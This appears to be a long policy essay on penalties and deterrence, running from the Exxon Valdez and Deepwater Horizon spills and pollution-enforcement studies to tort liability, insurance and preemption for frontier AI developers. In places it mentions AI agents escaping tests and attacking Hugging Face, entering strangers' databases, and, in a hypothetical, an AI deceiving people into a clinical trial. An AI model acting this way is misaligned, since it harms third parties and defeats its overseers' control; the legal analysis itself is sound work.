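On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Witnesses said its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had drunk at least five double vodkas before sailing. He left the bridge two minutes before a critical turn, although nobody else on board had a licence to navigate those waters.

The amounts below come mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008).

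| Payment | Legal basis | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | Duty to remove the oil | Clean-up workers and contractors | About $2.1bn |
| Criminal fine, cut from $150m | Guilty plea under the Clean Water Act and two other statutes | Federal government | $25m |
| Criminal restitution | The same plea | United States and Alaska | $100m |
| Restoration of natural resources | Civil settlement with the United States and Alaska | Both governments | At least $900m |
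| Voluntary payments | Private settlements | Fishermen, property owners and others | $303m |
| Remaining compensation | Private claims in the main lawsuit | Fishermen and Native Alaskans | About $42m |
| Punitive damages | Maritime law | A class of more than 32,000 people | $507.5m |
| Total, without interest | | | About $4.0bn |

A jury had set the punitive damages at $5bn, and an appeals court halved them. Exxon told the Supreme Court that the Clean Water Act's penalties ruled out punitive damages. The justices disagreed, because they saw no clear sign that Congress meant to replace every other remedy for pollution.

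The Court did find the award too large. Justice David Souter objected mainly that punitive damages are unpredictable, so a company cannot tell in advance what it risks. Studies of thousands of verdicts showed that punitive damages are typically smaller than compensation. The Court therefore held that in maritime cases without malice or other exceptional blame, punitive damages should not exceed compensatory damages. It put the relevant compensation at $507.5m, which became the maximum punitive award.

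The ruling applies only to federal maritime law. Fortune's *Supreme Court slashes $2.5B Exxon Valdez award* (2008) highlights the last footnote, where Souter suggested that the Constitution might have imposed the same 1:1 limit in this case.

Punitive damages against Exxon were arguably justified on economic grounds because the $507.5m in compensatory damages left out the damage to wildlife and coastline, which was probably much larger. The multiplier rule alone would call for no increase, since a tanker stuck on a reef is easy to trace to its owner and Exxon had almost no chance of escaping liability.

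Economists working for Alaska, led by Richard Carson, tried to measure that damage in 1991 by asking American households what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. The median answer was about $31, or $2.8bn across the country. Adding clean-up costs and private losses brings the total harm to about $5.4bn.

| Punitive damages | Exxon's total payments | Compared with harm of $5.4bn |
|---|---|---|
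| None | $3.5bn | $1.9bn too little |
| $507.5m (Supreme Court) | $4.0bn | $1.4bn too little |
| $2.5bn (appeals court) | $6.0bn | $0.6bn too much |
| $5bn (jury) | $8.5bn | $3.1bn too much |

On these figures, the appeals court came closest. The survey method is controversial, partly because respondents never have to pay the sums they name, and Exxon funded much of the criticism of it. If the environmental harm was half as large, the Supreme Court's figure was almost exactly right. Inflation weakens the case for that figure, since $507.5m was worth much less in 2008 than in 1989.

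### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days, and a judge later found that about 3.2 million barrels had reached the sea, roughly twelve times the Exxon Valdez spill.

The criminal case finished first. In January 2013 BP pleaded guilty to 14 counts and was sentenced to pay $4bn, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Eleven counts were for manslaughter, one was for obstructing Congress, and the other two were under the Clean Water Act and bird-protection laws (Justice Department's *United States v. BP Exploration and Production, Inc*).

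The civil case depended partly on how careless BP had been. The maximum Clean Water Act penalty was $1,100 a barrel for an ordinary spill and $4,300 for one caused by gross negligence, or extreme carelessness. The government proved gross negligence at trial, as the Justice Department noted when it announced the settlement. That finding raised the maximum penalty from about $3.5bn to $13.7bn. BP settled for $5.5bn, and WGBH's *U.S. Settles Claims Against BP Over Deepwater Horizon Spill For $20 Billion* (2015) noted that the government might have collected more in court.

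| Payment | Legal basis | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fines and other payments | Guilty plea | Mostly a wildlife foundation and a federal oil-spill fund | $4bn |
| Civil penalty | Clean Water Act | 80% to restoring the Gulf region, the rest to the federal oil-spill fund | $5.5bn |
| Natural-resource damages | Oil Pollution Act | Federal and state governments, as trustees | $8.1bn, plus up to $0.7bn for injuries still unknown |
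| States' economic losses | State claims | Five Gulf states | $4.9bn |
| Local economic losses | Local claims | Cities, counties and other local bodies | Up to $1bn |
| Damage assessment, lost royalties and other costs | Several statutes | Mostly governments | $0.6bn |
| Penalty for misleading investors | Securities law | Investors | $0.5bn |
| Private claims, clean-up and everything else | Oil Pollution Act, maritime law and the duty to remove oil | Residents, businesses and clean-up workers | About $28bn |

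(The figures for the states and local governments come from Fortune (2015), and the natural-resource figures from the Justice Department. The last row is what remains of the $53.7bn that BP had set aside by October 2015, as reported in Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B* (2015).)

BP settled with most private claimants in 2012, with no overall cap on payments. It first estimated the cost at $7.8bn and later complained in court that the settlement was paying businesses the spill had never hurt. By early 2018 BP put its total bill at about $65bn. Its shareholders bore less, because American companies can usually deduct compensation, though not fines, from their taxable profits. Transocean, which owned the rig, paid a further $1.4bn in civil and criminal penalties.

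We can roughly assume that BP's payments for the clean-up and the economic claims matched those losses, and compare its other payments with the environmental damage. Those other payments, from the criminal case, the civil penalty and the natural-resource damages, came to $18.3bn. Another group of economists, led by Richard Bishop, surveyed households for the government and in 2017 valued the environmental damage at $17.2bn. BP therefore seems to have paid close to the full value of the harm, while Exxon's equivalent payments came to $1.5bn for damage valued at $2.8bn.

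Between the two spills, Congress responded to the *Exxon Valdez* by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which strengthened claims for damage to natural resources and raised penalties. But BP's bill is a poor guide to what another driller would pay. The act capped damages for an offshore spill at $75m, on top of clean-up costs, unless the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP said it would not rely on the cap. A driller that had done neither could have used it, and a much smaller one with a bill the size of BP's would have gone bankrupt.

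Prosecutors had far less success against individuals. They charged the two highest-ranking BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, and a former senior executive with obstructing Congress (Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*). The manslaughter charges never went to trial. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received ten months' probation, and juries acquitted the other supervisor and the executive. An engineer who had deleted text messages about the spill also received probation, and nobody went to prison.

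BP admitted to 11 counts of manslaughter, but no court convicted an individual of them. Its managers may have concluded that a disaster would cost shareholders a lot and managers little, though they presumably faced legal bills and damage to their careers. That may not matter much if companies can reward careful managers and penalise careless ones, but the money BP paid came from shareholders who were not on the rig.

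### What small fines do to ordinary pollution

Disasters are too rare to show statistically whether penalties work, but routine violations are common enough. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Just under half broke their discharge limits at least once, and regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

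The two economists tested whether mills were less likely to break their limits in the year after their state's regulator had fined any mill. They allowed for differences between states and years, and for each mill's history. One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and by just over a quarter in the year after that. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that was. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations less than an extra fine did.

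Whether the regulator issued a fine mattered much more than the fine's size. A fine 1% larger was associated with about 0.1% fewer violations, so doubling every fine would cut violations by only about 7%. Shimshack and Ward think the main effect came from the regulator's reputation, because mills were unsure how strict the regulator would be and learned from what happened to their neighbours. A $48,000 fine is tiny for a large mill, but it can be a sign that harsher penalties will follow.

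Such a large effect from so few fines is reason for some caution. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any, and a state that starts fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways that are not in the data. The data on violations also came from the mills' own reports. The researchers found no sign that reported pollution rose when an inspector was present, which would have suggested that mills were under-reporting the rest of the time.

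Regulators also have to decide whom to fine. *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) covers 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states between 2000 and 2006. Only about 3% of plants were in serious violation in any month, and the median fine was $5,000. Frequent violators paid about six times as much per violation as other plants. Yet a small increase in enforcement deterred more than ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at plants that rarely broke the rules than when they aimed it at frequent violators.

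The main reason is that keeping a threat credible takes more work when a plant violates often. Suppose a regulator wants two plants to expect an extra $10,000 fine for every violation. If one plant breaks the rules once in five years and the other five times a year, the regulator has to bring 25 times as many cases against the second. Frequent violators responded more to a tougher threat, but not by nearly enough to justify the extra work.

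Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion for air pollution. The EPA puts repeat offenders on a list of high-priority violators, who face closer scrutiny and higher fines. They used data on more than 100,000 plants to estimate a model of when a plant invests in cleaner equipment. The model predicts that damage from pollution would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines.

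Both findings can be right. Plants with few violations have a strong reason to stay off the list, so harsh treatment of a few offenders can deter plants that never experience it. Shimshack and Ward asked where the next dollar of enforcement would do the most good, given that regulators were already much harsher on frequent violators. They also counted violations, while Blundell and colleagues measured the damage, most of which can come from a few very dirty plants.

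### Do private suits add to public enforcement?

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, found that where citizens sued, public agencies monitored polluters more but punished them less. They used differences between courts to separate the effect of private suits from the other reasons why some places see more enforcement. Adding a second enforcer can therefore raise the total sanction, T, by less than the penalties that enforcer imposes.

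Citizen suits are also fairly rare. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, reports that courts rarely decide more than 20 Clean Water Act citizen suits a year, while the EPA reported an average of 255 settlements a year between 2000 and 2005. Most plaintiffs are interest groups and other repeat players, not neighbours of the polluting plant.

Gardner used the letters that plaintiffs must send before suing, so his data include disputes that never reached court. He found that interest groups were less likely to sue where the EPA had done little enforcement, even though a backstop would be most useful there. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, similarly found that the geography of citizen suits reinforces gaps in environmental protection between places.

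Since plaintiffs cannot keep the penalties, their lawyers' fees matter a lot. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes a few groups and law firms in California that repeatedly sue over stormwater from industrial sites and recover their fees. Because a fee depends on the lawyers' work and on winning, not on how much harm the stormwater does, such suits could easily concentrate on violations that are simple to prove from the polluter's own reports.

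### Polluters lose little reputation

Companies that commit fraud lose far more through damaged reputation than through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly tested whether the same is true of polluters in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). For 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000, they compared the abnormal fall in the company's share price in the two days around the first press report with the fines, damages and clean-up costs.

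Share prices fell after environmental violations, but by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, which leaves little or nothing for lost reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and repeated the analysis with newer cases. Prices fell by less in the newer cases, and the paper again found no significant reputational loss on average.

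A paper mill's pollution does not change the paper its customers buy. The British study of financial firms found the same pattern for a quite different kind of misconduct when the victims were not customers. For polluters, R in the formula for T is close to zero, so legal sanctions have to supply nearly all the deterrence.

Environmental penalties may be inconsistent. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the 2005 study, could explain very little of why some polluters paid much more than others. Some of that variation must reflect unobserved differences in harm. But if it was mostly arbitrary, companies could not have predicted how much they would save by taking better precautions.

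### Oil spills, paper mills and AI agents

Like the polluters, AI developers probably lose little business when they harm strangers, so deterrence has to come mainly from liability. The oil spill cases show that combined liability can come close to matching the harm from a disaster, but it did so only because the spills were visible, the source was certain, the companies were rich and the Clean Water Act penalty grew with the number of barrels spilled. SB 53, by contrast, sets a flat maximum penalty per violation.

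Governments, acting as trustees, could also claim natural-resource damages for harm to resources that nobody in particular owned. These damages were the largest single item in BP's settlement with the governments. American law has no such trustee for the internet, so when AI agents escape and thousands of companies have to spend more on security, no public body has a clear right to recover the cost for all of them. A state's public nuisance claim is the closest equivalent.

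Paper mills are a better comparison for minor incidents, such as an agent that uses a stranger's computing power or fills in a form on a government website. Small fines worked there because regulators knew about most violations. The mills reported every month, and anyone who falsified a report risked prison. AI developers have no duty to report most minor escapes, and a $48,000 fine would do little to deter a developer that expected the authorities to miss nearly every violation.

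The mills also knew how to comply, and they could usually cut their discharges through better training and maintenance, without buying new equipment. Nobody has shown that AI developers can contain their agents as easily, so a fine might lead developers to run fewer tests instead of safer ones.

The August letter from 15 attorneys general to OpenAI resembles the formal notices that had no detectable effect on the mills' pollution. A first penalty, even a small one, might change behaviour at several companies at once, because there are only a few frontier developers, they watch one another's legal troubles closely, and none of them yet knows how strict the states will be.

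## Are AI developers under-deterred or over-deterred in total?

Nobody can yet measure T, the total a frontier developer expects to pay when its model does harm, because so few suits against developers have reached a judgment. People therefore argue from how the harms happen, what developers and their insurers could pay, and how courts are likely to treat them. A child harmed by a chatbot, a company whose servers an AI agent enters, and a city that loses its power supply would have very different chances of collecting compensation.

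### Why developers may pay too little

Victims have to show what caused their loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

A developer sued over a crime committed with its model can blame the criminal. American courts usually don't hold a company liable for a crime it could not have foreseen, and some have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable crimes. AI developers would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable, since they publish warnings about it, but van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on whether developers are liable for foreseeable misuse, as they do on guns.

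Some losses give rise to no claim. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a customer. Negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so the customer could not recover from the developer. He also describes an agent that keeps entering someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and security. Ordinary tort law gives that owner no claim either. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered may be in this position, unless a computer-crime statute gives them a claim.

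The largest harms would exceed what any developer owns. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13m, so a disaster that killed a million people would do about $13tn of harm. OpenAI's investors valued the company at $300bn in March 2025. Suppose a developer worth that much runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing such a disaster. The expected harm is $1.3bn a year, but if the disaster would destroy the company, its owners' expected loss is only $30m a year. The threat of ruin therefore gives them about a fortieth of the incentive they ought to have. If the disaster killed everyone or left no working courts, nobody could sue.

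### Weil's proposal: make developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has the best-known plan for closing these gaps. *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) starts with strict liability, which American law already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil thinks courts ask questions that are too narrow in negligence cases. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

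Strict liability doesn't address harms too large for a company to pay for, so Weil adds punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more cunning one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the company pay for both the injuries and the risk of the larger disaster.

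The extra charge for each near miss, or "warning shot", depends on how many happen for each catastrophe. If there are N near misses and the catastrophe would cost C, each near miss should carry an extra charge of C ÷ N. For the $13tn disaster, 1,000 near misses would mean a charge of $13bn each, which a rich developer might be able to pay. Ten would mean $1.3tn each, which nobody could pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that his plan would probably fail with only ten.

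In the comments on his earlier summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also says the extra damages should be available only if the most cost-effective further step to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. They would be due if the cheapest way to stop the deception in the clinical trial was to train the system to be more honest, but not if it was to have a person approve every message to volunteers, since that would leave the system as deceptive as before.

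This rule partly answers a critic who worried that the plan would discourage only small incidents. Weil agrees that developers might work hard to prevent these warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe they foreshadow, and he wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks rise and fall together.

His rule determines which harms qualify, but it does not ensure that they are discovered. A developer that could stop outsiders from tracing nine in ten incidents to its models would cut its liability by 90% without reducing the danger. At $13bn per incident, developers would have a far stronger incentive to keep poor logs than under any existing penalty.

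Courts would also have to change a lot of law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A $13bn charge on top of $10m in compensation would be 1,300 times. Weil prefers legislation to waiting for judges, partly because developers would know the rule before anything goes wrong. A statute could drop the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

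The last part of the plan is compulsory insurance, with cover that rises with the danger of a model's capabilities. Before training or releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer with no stake in winning the AI race to cover it. This would help restrain executives who do not expect any near misses.

Weil admits that even with liability, developers will spend too little on safety research that benefits their rivals, and that nobody could sue a lab whose published work pushed a competitor into a hasty release.

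### Why developers may pay too much

A general-purpose model creates a lot of value that its developer never collects. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicine doses are worth $50m a year to users and bring the developer $1m, but a few users harm themselves with the information, at a cost of $5m. A developer strictly liable for that harm would lose $4m by allowing the answers, so it would block them, and society would be $45m worse off.

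Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for allowing the answers, because doing so was reasonable. This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence. Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision. In the example, a developer with a $100m annual grant would still block the answers, because it keeps the grant either way. To change the decision, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no government could do.

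Weil also argues that if AI is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. That is true for a bank that buys a coding agent, but much less true for people who use a chatbot for free or who benefit from someone else's use of one.

Liability could be hardest on developers that are small or that publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a copy. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would, or should, make the original developer pay for a wrong diagnosis. Courts have refused to hold makers of sound components responsible for other firms' defective products, partly because nobody can insure against every possible use. A developer that gives its weights away also earns nothing from most copies and cannot recall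 them. Legal costs weigh more heavily on small developers, because defending suits in several states costs a firm with $50m in revenue about as much as one with $50bn.

Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care makes these problems worse. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, proposed in 2025 that developers certified by approved private bodies be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse.

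### Does negligence work better when the developer cannot pay?

Ramakrishnan's second argument for negligence concerns catastrophes. Under strict liability, a developer that could not pay for a $1tn disaster has no reason to prefer it to a $5tn one, since it would lose everything either way. Under negligence, taking more care might persuade a jury to find the developer not liable.

He gives an example in which a developer with $5bn in assets could cause $200bn of harm. The first four columns below follow from his figures. The last three show what the developer itself would expect to pay, assuming that courts judge care perfectly.

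| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require advanced measures | Negligence, if courts require comprehensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | **$60m** | $60m | **$60m** |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | **$50m** | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m | $200m | $200m |

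Under strict liability the developer chooses basic measures, while negligence can lead it to choose advanced ones, which supports Ramakrishnan. But if courts require the comprehensive measures that society needs, the developer goes back to basic ones, because it would rather risk bankruptcy than spend $200m. Comprehensive measures become its cheapest option only if it has about $30bn in assets under negligence, or $37.5bn under strict liability.

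Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can condemn the decision to release a model. In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that it cannot when no known precaution would have prevented what the model did. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have long been willing to say that some things are too dangerous to do. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, people should not play it there. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

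He is probably right about deaths linked to chatbots, where a jury is unlikely to accept a developer's claim that it could not have known. Weil's worry applies more strongly when a developer ran every test its rivals run and still lost control of its agents, because the plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that the whole industry was moving too fast.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in the worst cases. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury without other evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as urging a user to commit suicide. He also wants developers to owe a duty to prevent some financial and emotional harms, which would help the defrauded customer. These changes would make liability more likely for a model's worst behaviour without changing it for the medicine answers.

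### What developers and their insurers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of commercial liability cover. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP more than three times that. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject.

The largest technology companies could pay a $20bn bill themselves, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In mid-2025, the same bill would probably have bankrupted smaller developers such as Mistral, which had about $30m in annual revenue, or Cohere, which had about $100m.

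OpenAI was hard to classify then and still is. Its revenue was running at about $50bn a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), so $20bn is about five months of sales. But The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter. OpenAI could pay the $20bn only if investors kept lending to it or buying its shares after the disaster.

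Existing insurance probably covers most small accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what they pay for any one incident. Catastrophic AI risk is therefore largely uninsured.

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because an insured company has less reason to prevent harm it will not have to pay for. Insurers can also reduce accidents by inspecting the companies they cover, charging careless ones more and paying for safety research. According to Trout, this second effect tends to be larger for rare disasters that hurt people other than a company's customers, since a company that injures its customers already loses business. A broad insurance requirement would do little. Trout recommends a narrow one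 that covers only catastrophes and a few large developers, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owns, because it would just be insuring itself.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. The race for market share and the founders' overconfidence seem more important, and Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash. That conclusion depends on the amount of liability. Trout chose $20bn because insurers could cover it, but inability to pay matters most for disasters that cost many times more.

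### How jurors might divide the blame

T also depends on how much of the fault a jury assigns to the developer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 American adults recruited online. Each person judged two of four invented accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping call, a diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company providing the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

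Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the system in at least one. In 73% of the verdicts that blamed it, some of the system's share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. If each party paid its own share of a $1m loss, the company would owe $300,000, compared with $550,000 if it had absorbed the system's share.

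The 73% figure overstates the problem because it includes participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, as American courts often do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. After allowing for that, blame moved to the victim or user in 27% of the verdicts (26 of 95). The participants also decided alone, after reading a short description, with no lawyers to argue that the company was responsible for its own software. California's AB 316 bars defendants from pleading that their AI acted autonomously, but jurors may still believe that it did.

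In the last round, some participants learned about legal rules under which payments change sharply at a threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear half the fault, and a live calculator showed them the effect on payments. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Nguyen and colleagues therefore think legislators could safely adopt joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any careless defendant. In the example, the company would owe $750,000 if the user had no money. That would make up for blame wrongly shifted to the user, but it would also make the company pay for the user's own carelessness.

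### Tort as a support for regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues take a position between Weil's and the case for protecting developers. If forced to choose, they would pick regulation over tort law because of tort law's gaps in causation and the limits on what developers can pay. They would still keep tort law, partly because an industry would find it harder to influence fifty states' courts than one agency.

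They add a problem that higher damages would not fix. The companies most eager to release models will tend to be those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". A developer that is sure its model is harmless expects to pay nothing, whatever the penalty. A rule that applies to every developer does not depend on how safe each one thinks its model is.

In 2024 there was almost no American regulation for tort law to support, and no case law on general-purpose models. One hypothetical case discussed then was a model that writes a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Courts have also begun to hear cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, over a teenager's suicide. In January 2026 the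 company and Google agreed to settle that suit and four related ones.

Regulation has changed less. The California and New York statutes do not specify how safe a model must be, so a court looking for a standard of care will find little in them beyond the developer's own promises.

Ramakrishnan, who helped write the 2024 article, now calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", mainly because it discourages developers from investigating risks. It could also encourage recklessness, because a company that expects a ruinous judgment may rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. Stacked penalties put a developer in that position sooner, especially if it is already losing billions.

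### Which harms attract too much liability, and which too little?

Over-deterrence is most plausible for ordinary injuries to users. Insurance covers many of these harms, customers can leave, and several states could each collect penalties for the same misleading statement. Developers would probably respond by blocking useful answers. But individual victims still have to prove causation to jurors who may blame them or the software. The total, T, could therefore be too high for a misleading claim that millions of people saw and too low for a single death.

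For attacks on third parties, T looks too low. Lost business is a weak deterrent when the victims aren't customers. Many victims may never discover who attacked them, and tort law may not cover their losses if the agent damaged nothing. California's penalties could also be tiny if the court counts each loss of control as a single violation. Over-deterrence is a danger here mainly if a court grants some plaintiffs' request for an order that stops developers from building new models.

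For catastrophes, T is far too low, and adding penalties after the event would not raise it, because the developer's assets already limit what it can pay. Weil, Ramakrishnan, Trout, and van der Merwe and colleagues propose different remedies, but each would make developers pay or take precautions before a disaster. In the example with $200bn of harm, comprehensive measures cost the developer $145m more than basic ones under strict liability. A guaranteed penalty slightly above $145m for releasing a model without comprehensive measures would close that gap, and a developer with $5bn could afford to pay it. SB 53's maximum of $1m per violation is less than a hundredth of that.

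## Which legal tools stop regimes from duplicating or contradicting each other?

Some legal tools determine whose safety standard a developer must meet, and others stop several sanctions for one failure from accumulating. Liability is probably too heavy for some AI harms and too light for others, so cutting it across the board would do damage. For example, a federal law that protected every compliant developer from state claims would remove overlapping consumer penalties, but it would also remove claims by strangers whose servers an agent breaks into.

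### When should a regulator's standard replace the court's?

Logue (2010), in *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort*, asks how a court deciding a negligence case should treat regulation that already covers the same conduct. In his example, an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100,000 of harm, for an expected harm of $100, and a $30 precaution would eliminate the risk.

Suppose a regulator requires the $30 precaution and catches everyone who skips it. The rule is then both an efficient floor and an efficient ceiling, because no firm should spend less or more than $30. Lawsuits would cost money and deter nobody, though they would not make firms overspend, since a firm that has spent $30 is safe from both the regulator and the courts. Logue therefore says tort law should give way completely, so that even a firm that broke the rule faces only the regulator.

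Suppose the regulator knows only that every firm should spend at least $5, which would cut the expected harm from $100 to $80. Some firms could eliminate the remaining $80 by spending another $25, but for others it would cost more than $80. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it requires $5 from everyone. If obeying this rule protected firms from lawsuits, the first group would stop at $5, and society would lose $55 for each of them. Courts should therefore stay free to decide that a firm that obeyed the rule should have done more.

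A rule can also be right but badly enforced. If the penalty for skipping the $30 precaution is $100 and the regulator catches one firm in 100, the expected penalty is $1, so firms will ignore the rule. The threat of a lawsuit adds $100 in expected damages, which is enough to make them take the precaution.

| The regulator's rule | If the firm obeyed it | If the firm broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right and fully enforced | No lawsuit | No lawsuit; the regulator punishes the firm |
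| Exactly right but under-enforced | Not negligent | Negligent |
| Only a minimum | The court decides | Negligent, if the breach contributed to the harm |

The test covers how carefully people carry out an activity but not how much of it they do, so strict liability can be useful even when a rule is perfect and everyone obeys it. Logue also accepts that anyone who thinks tort law exists to repair wrongs would keep the lawsuits whatever the regulator does.

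No AI statute in force in the United States comes close to passing the test. SB 53 leaves the content of a safety plan largely to the developer, so it does not set even a minimum standard of care. On Logue's reasoning, courts should therefore keep their full role.

### Preemption and what Congress writes

Preemption is the strongest way to settle which standard governs, because it lets federal law displace state law, including tort claims. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two preemption cases about products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

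In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient lost her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug directly into a vein and some of it reached an artery. A jury agreed with her that the label should have warned more clearly against this method. The drug's maker argued that the FDA had approved the label, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The majority reasoned that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers know more about their own products, and that lawsuits uncover dangers the agency misses. In Logue's terms, the majority treated the approved label as a floor. The dissenters thought the FDA had weighed the danger carefully and chosen the right warning, which would make the label a ceiling too.

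In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a suit over a heart catheter that burst during an operation. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the justices held that a tort verdict is such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

Logue's test fits the reasoning in *Levine* well, but it does not explain why the two cases came out differently, because the FDA closely reviews both high-risk devices and new drugs before approving them. The main difference is that Congress wrote a preemption clause for devices and none for prescription drugs. Several AI bills now before Congress contain preemption clauses, and a broad word like "requirements" could decide whether the family of someone harmed by a chatbot can sue.

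Preemption may also protect a company that lied to get its approval. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court blocked state suits that accused a company of defrauding the FDA, because the agency can punish fraud itself. The law professor Catherine Sharkey has proposed a compromise, which Logue finds reasonable, that would let patients sue once the agency finds fraud. For AI, this would work only if the agency had the staff to check developers' test results, since a developer whose fraud went undetected would keep its protection.

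### Compliance defences and negligence per se

Preemption requires federal law, but states can decide how far compliance with regulation protects a firm from claims under their own tort law. Usually compliance counts only as evidence of reasonable care. Several states, including Texas and New Jersey, go further and presume that a product is not defective if it meets the relevant government standard, though the injured person can rebut this presumption. Logue thinks the presumption may work well if plaintiffs can rebut it by showing that the standard was only a minimum, but expects too little deterrence if they cannot.

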